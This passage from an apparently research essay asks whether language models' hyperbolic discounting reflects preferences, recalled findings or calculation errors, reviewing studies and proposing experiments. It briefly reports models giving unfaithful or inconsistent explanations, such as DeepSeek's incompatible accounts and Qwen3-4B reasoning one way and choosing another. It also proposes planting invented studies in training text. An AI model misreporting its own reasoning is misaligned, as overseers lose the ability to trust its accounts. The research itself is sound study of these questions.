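DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with its explanation. Under hyperbolic discounting, starting to wait at question 7 implies a k between 0.018 and 0.024 per day, and starting at question 5 implies a k between 0.009 and 0.013. These ranges are close to the Kirby study's averages for heroin patients and controls. But this is a weak test, because any answer from question 5 to question 8 gives a k between 0.009 and 0.031.

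There are also good reasons not to trust the explanation. The original prompt had asked for only a number, so DeepSeek wrote its explanation afterwards. It gave two incompatible accounts in one conversation, and the second followed a question that might have sounded like a challenge. Its developers may have trained it to deny having preferences. The theory it cited doesn't fit the question well, since neither payment was immediate.

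The reasons a model writes before answering can also be unreliable. Qwen3-4B, for example, argued for taking the money today and then chose to wait. DeepSeek's explanation shows that it has learned about research on discounting and can use it when asked. It could therefore have based its original answer on recalling that research, but the explanation is little evidence that it did.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

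Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on one million equations and no other text. A typical equation was 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, which gives the present value of a payment of 1 after one period and a payment of 10 after two, with a discount factor of γ = 0.8. All the discounting in the equations was exponential.

The researchers chose numbers that resemble those people encounter in daily life. They drew the probabilities and discount factors from a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, like the probabilities that English phrases describe. They drew the sums of money from a power law with an exponent of −0.945, so small sums were much more common than large ones, as they are among debits from British bank accounts. They trained other versions on evenly spread numbers or on equations with corrupted answers.

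Zhu and colleagues rewrote the options from the two human experiments as equations and recorded Arithmetic-GPT's activations as it processed them. The model doesn't make choices itself, so they fitted a regression that used these activations to predict how often people chose each option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices the regression explained on questions not used to fit it.

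| Basis of the predictions | Experiment with 221 people | Experiment with 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 57.1% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 56.7% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers, corrupted answers | 55.3% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, reading the choices as text | 52.7% | 89.9% |
| Neural network trained on the human choices | 58.7% | 84.9% |

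Arithmetic-GPT predicts people's choices about as well as a network trained directly on them. It also beats the standard hyperbolic formula on the data used for fitting, by 67.8% to 53.4% in the smaller experiment and 95.5% to 36.1% in the larger one. The comparison with the hyperbolic formula favors Arithmetic-GPT, because the regression has hundreds of adjustable weights and the formula has very few.

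The untrained version, with random weights, still explained half of the variation in the larger experiment, which shows how much the regression can explain by itself. Training on arithmetic raised that share a lot, but using realistic numbers added little.

Training on realistic numbers had a clearer effect on the model's internal representation of discount factors. Zhu and colleagues took the activations for 0.99^0, 0.99^1 and so on up to 0.99^30, and reduced each set to a single score. These scores roughly followed a hyperbola, even though the training data contained only exponential discounting. The versions trained on other numbers showed fewer human-like distortions, and so did Llama 3. The fitted k of 0.08 is hard to compare with human values because the researchers had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

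The way they wrote the human choices as equations may also be a problem. They treated a discount factor of 0.85 per year as equivalent to 0.98 per month or 0.99 per day. But over 30 days, a factor of 0.99 per day takes 26% off a payment's value, while 0.85 per year takes off only 1.3%. If the equations used these rounded factors, they discounted payments much more steeply when delays were given in days than when they were given in years, and some of the human-like pattern could have come from the inputs.

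Even so, these results weaken the claim that models copy people's choices. A language model's activations can predict what people choose without showing that the model copies them, since a model that has read nothing about people can predict almost as well. The results mostly weaken the resemblance as evidence that models are recalling people's choices or playing a person. They weaken it less as evidence that models learn from regularities in text, because the realistic numbers came from English phrases and bank records.

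The results don't show that learning arithmetic makes a model present-biased, because Arithmetic-GPT made no choices itself. The regression used human choices to determine which of the model's activations counted in favour of waiting.

### Human-like framing without a human-like curve

If models recall published findings, they should reproduce the famous ones. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models reproduce three. The models are more patient about larger sums (the magnitude effect), they treat delayed gains and delayed losses differently (the sign effect), and their choices change when the question lists each option's zero payoff on the other date (the hidden-zero effect).

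The models discounted exponentially, whereas people's choices fit a hyperbola better. The models also didn't show the decimal effect, in which people discount round sums like $25.00 more steeply than sums like $25.12. The study concludes that the models weren't simply reproducing published findings.

The exponential curve is the better evidence for this conclusion. Hyperbolic discounting is probably the best-known finding in the field, so a model repeating the literature should have reproduced it. The decimal effect is much more obscure, so a model could easily repeat the literature without showing it. The exponential curve conflicts with the hyperbola that *Utility Engineering* fitted to GPT-4o's choices, so its shape may depend on the model or the prompt.

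The study suggests that regularities in text, rather than any valuation of the payments, could explain the magnitude effect. In the models' representations of words, large sums were closer than small sums to words about delay and the future. So far this evidence is only a correlation, and people may write about large sums and the future together because they are more patient about large sums. A researcher could test the explanation by training a model on text in which an invented currency appears mostly alongside words about the present, and checking whether the model becomes less patient about payments in that currency.

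### Mistakes that produce a hyperbola

In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested whether people's hyperbolic choices come from mistakes. They gave 500 people ordinary choices about delayed payments, along with matching problems they call atemporal mirrors, which involve no delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, for example, a mirror offered "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, and paid the result immediately. Each mirror has a correct answer, and time preference can't explain a wrong one.

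In the mirrors, people made the same kind of error as in the dated choices, undervaluing payments that shrank a few times and overvaluing payments that shrank many times. In the dated choices, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, so the pattern was 86% as strong. The usual method of estimating β gave 0.85 in the mirrors, which most researchers would take as clear evidence of present bias.

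Answers that change too little with the number of steps are enough to produce this pattern. For example, someone unsure how much $50 is worth after several cuts of 4% might give an answer halfway between the correct value and $25.

| Times shrunk | Correct value | Halfway answer | Loss per step implied by the halfway answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $36.50 | 27% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $27.82 | 4.8% |
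| 84 | $1.62 | $13.31 | 1.6% |

The true loss is 4% at every step, but this person seems very impatient over short delays and very patient over long ones.

Enke and colleagues also linked mistakes to the dated choices themselves. The correlation between people's answers to a mirror and to the matching dated choice was 0.34. In a separate experiment, 645 people rated their confidence in each dated choice and answered some questions twice. When they were fully confident and gave the same answer both times, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as large as in their other choices. In a third experiment, people's choices became more hyperbolic when the arithmetic was made harder, for example by writing $40 as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and they had only 25 seconds to answer.

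A front-end delay of four or six months lowered people's implied annual discount rate by 4.2 percentage points in the dated choices, but raised it by 3.8 points in the mirrors. This effect didn't depend on how confident people were in their choices. People therefore seem to have a small present bias that isn't a calculation error, along with a much larger hyperbolic pattern that comes mostly from such errors.

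If language models make similar mistakes, a hyperbolic curve like GPT-4o's is weak evidence of their preferences. Their arithmetic can be bad enough to produce such mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to solve expected-value equations, it got the whole-number part right in 39% of problems with realistic numbers and 21% of problems with evenly spread numbers. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models followed the exponential curve less closely. Random mistakes don't fit that trend, but a systematic mistake, such as never compounding interest, could.

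### Whether reasoning removes the pattern

If calculation errors cause non-exponential discounting, a model's discounting should become more exponential when it can reason before it answers. Reasoning seems to reduce some other departures from standard economic theory. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B with reasoning followed expected values closely when choosing between gambles, gave probabilities almost exactly their stated weight, and showed little sign of loss aversion. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models made more rational choices about risk than conversational models and were insensitive to the order and framing of the options. Their comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of this difference.

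Reasoning has had a less clear effect on choices about time. Qwen3-4B still required less compensation for longer waits, and Qwen3-8B discounted only weakly over short delays, which is the opposite of present bias. Goli and Singh found that reasoning made GPT-4 more patient, but their questions couldn't test for present bias. None of these studies reports whether reasoning changes the effect of a front-end delay.

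The prediction is also hard to test because an ordinary question about dated payments doesn't state a discount rate. A model only has to apply the 4% in a mirror, but in a dated choice it has to find a rate itself, perhaps from the market interest rate, a study it remembers or a guess about the user. Longer reasoning could correct the arithmetic, but it could also help the model work out what a typical person would do. Fish and colleagues found that recent models that explain their decisions apply a rate very accurately when the question states one. Calculation errors are therefore a more plausible explanation for small models and for models that have to answer in one word.

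Bini and colleagues provide some evidence against calculation errors as a general explanation for models' biases. As models become larger and more advanced, they often answer questions about beliefs more rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences become more human-like. If calculation errors caused both kinds of bias, both should shrink as models improve. However, models don't show every well-known human bias. People usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, but in *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B with reasoning did the reverse. The researchers suggest that its training to be helpful made it favour fair prices, a preference that neither imitation nor calculation errors would explain.

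### Whether an imitated preference is a preference

A model's present bias may count as its own preference even if the model learned from human text to favour immediate rewards. People also learn to be patient or impatient from those around them, and we don't usually say that a thrifty person's preference belongs to their parents.

A preference that a model learned from human text can still be the model's own, but acquiring someone's preference is different from acting it out. A child who has learned thrift from their parents will still save after leaving home, while an actor who plays a miser may spend freely once the play is over. Knowing the origin of a model's choices helps us judge whether the model is more like the child or the actor, and so what it will do when the situation changes.

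A model may always be answering as some character, including the assistant that most users talk to. In that case, the assistant's choices are the closest thing the model has to preferences of its own, and they also matter most in practice. Whether they amount to a stable preference depends on the four conditions in the previous section. A model that plays the same character whenever the prompt doesn't specify one could meet all four. Choices based on recall would probably fail the agreement condition, because recall should work only for familiar questions. Choices based on text regularities would fail if harmless changes in wording altered them.

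Stable choices don't necessarily reflect a preference, because they can also come from a calculation error. A chooser who always forgets to compound interest could give consistent answers, but would presumably change them on seeing the correct sum. A present-biased chooser could see the same sum and still want the money now. For this reason, Enke and colleagues argue that policymakers should treat hyperbolic choices about money as errors to reduce, not preferences to respect. Similarly, if an assistant choosing for a user turns down a later payment because it has miscalculated, the user would want the error corrected.

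### Experiments that would separate the explanations

No published study seems to have tested language models with atemporal mirrors. A researcher could find the smallest sum that a model accepts in place of $1,000 in three choices between dated payments and in one mirror. The table shows the predictions for two choosers. The first has β = 0.7 and δ = 0.96 per month. The second has no present bias and tries to apply the same δ, but never compounds the interest.

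| Question | Present-biased preference | Interest not compounded |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now, or a larger sum in 1 month | $1,488 | $1,042 |
| $1,000 in month 12, or a larger sum in month 13 | $1,042 | $1,042 |
| $1,000 now, or a larger sum in 60 months | $16,544 | $3,500 |
| $1,000 now, or a larger sum shrunk 60 times by 4% and paid now | $11,580 | $3,500 |

The first two questions test for present bias, and the last tests for calculation errors, since the correct answer is $11,580 whatever the model's time preference. The researcher should repeat all four with and without reasoning. If a hyperbolic pattern appears equally in the dated choices and the mirrors, and reasoning removes it from both, the pattern is probably a calculation error.

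A model that imitates a present-biased person could give the same answers as a model with a present-biased preference, so other tests are needed to tell them apart. Researchers could test for recall by comparing the model's answers to well-known questions, such as those in the Kirby questionnaire, with its answers to new questions that use different sums and dates but imply the same discount rates. A more direct method would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, but add invented studies to one copy's text reporting that people are unusually patient about immediate rewards. If that copy becomes more patient than the other, then descriptions of people can shape a model's choices even when the descriptions are false.

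The researcher could then ask the altered copy to choose as a typical person, as an AI, and for a user who states a constant discount rate. If the model is imitating a person, its answers should change most when it is asked to choose as one. If it has acquired a general preference, its answers should also change when it chooses as an AI, and perhaps in tasks that don't mention payments. If its answers change when it chooses for the user, it would be failing to follow the user's stated preference.

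Comparing a model's choices about money with its choices about effort would help to show what it imitates. A model that reproduces people's behaviour should show more present bias for effort than for money, as people do. A model that has learned only the general claim that people are present-biased should show about the same bias for both.

Finally, the researcher could show a model the consequences of its choices and let it revise them. Suppose a model chooses $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, but would accept 3% more for each single month of waiting. The researcher could point out that twelve such months would turn $1,000 into only $1,426. If the model then accepts the $1,500, its refusal was probably a mistake. The researcher would also have to challenge choices that contain no mistake, because Ozer and Nti found that models can treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer.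 A model that is responding to the arithmetic should correct its mistakes more often than it abandons sound choices.
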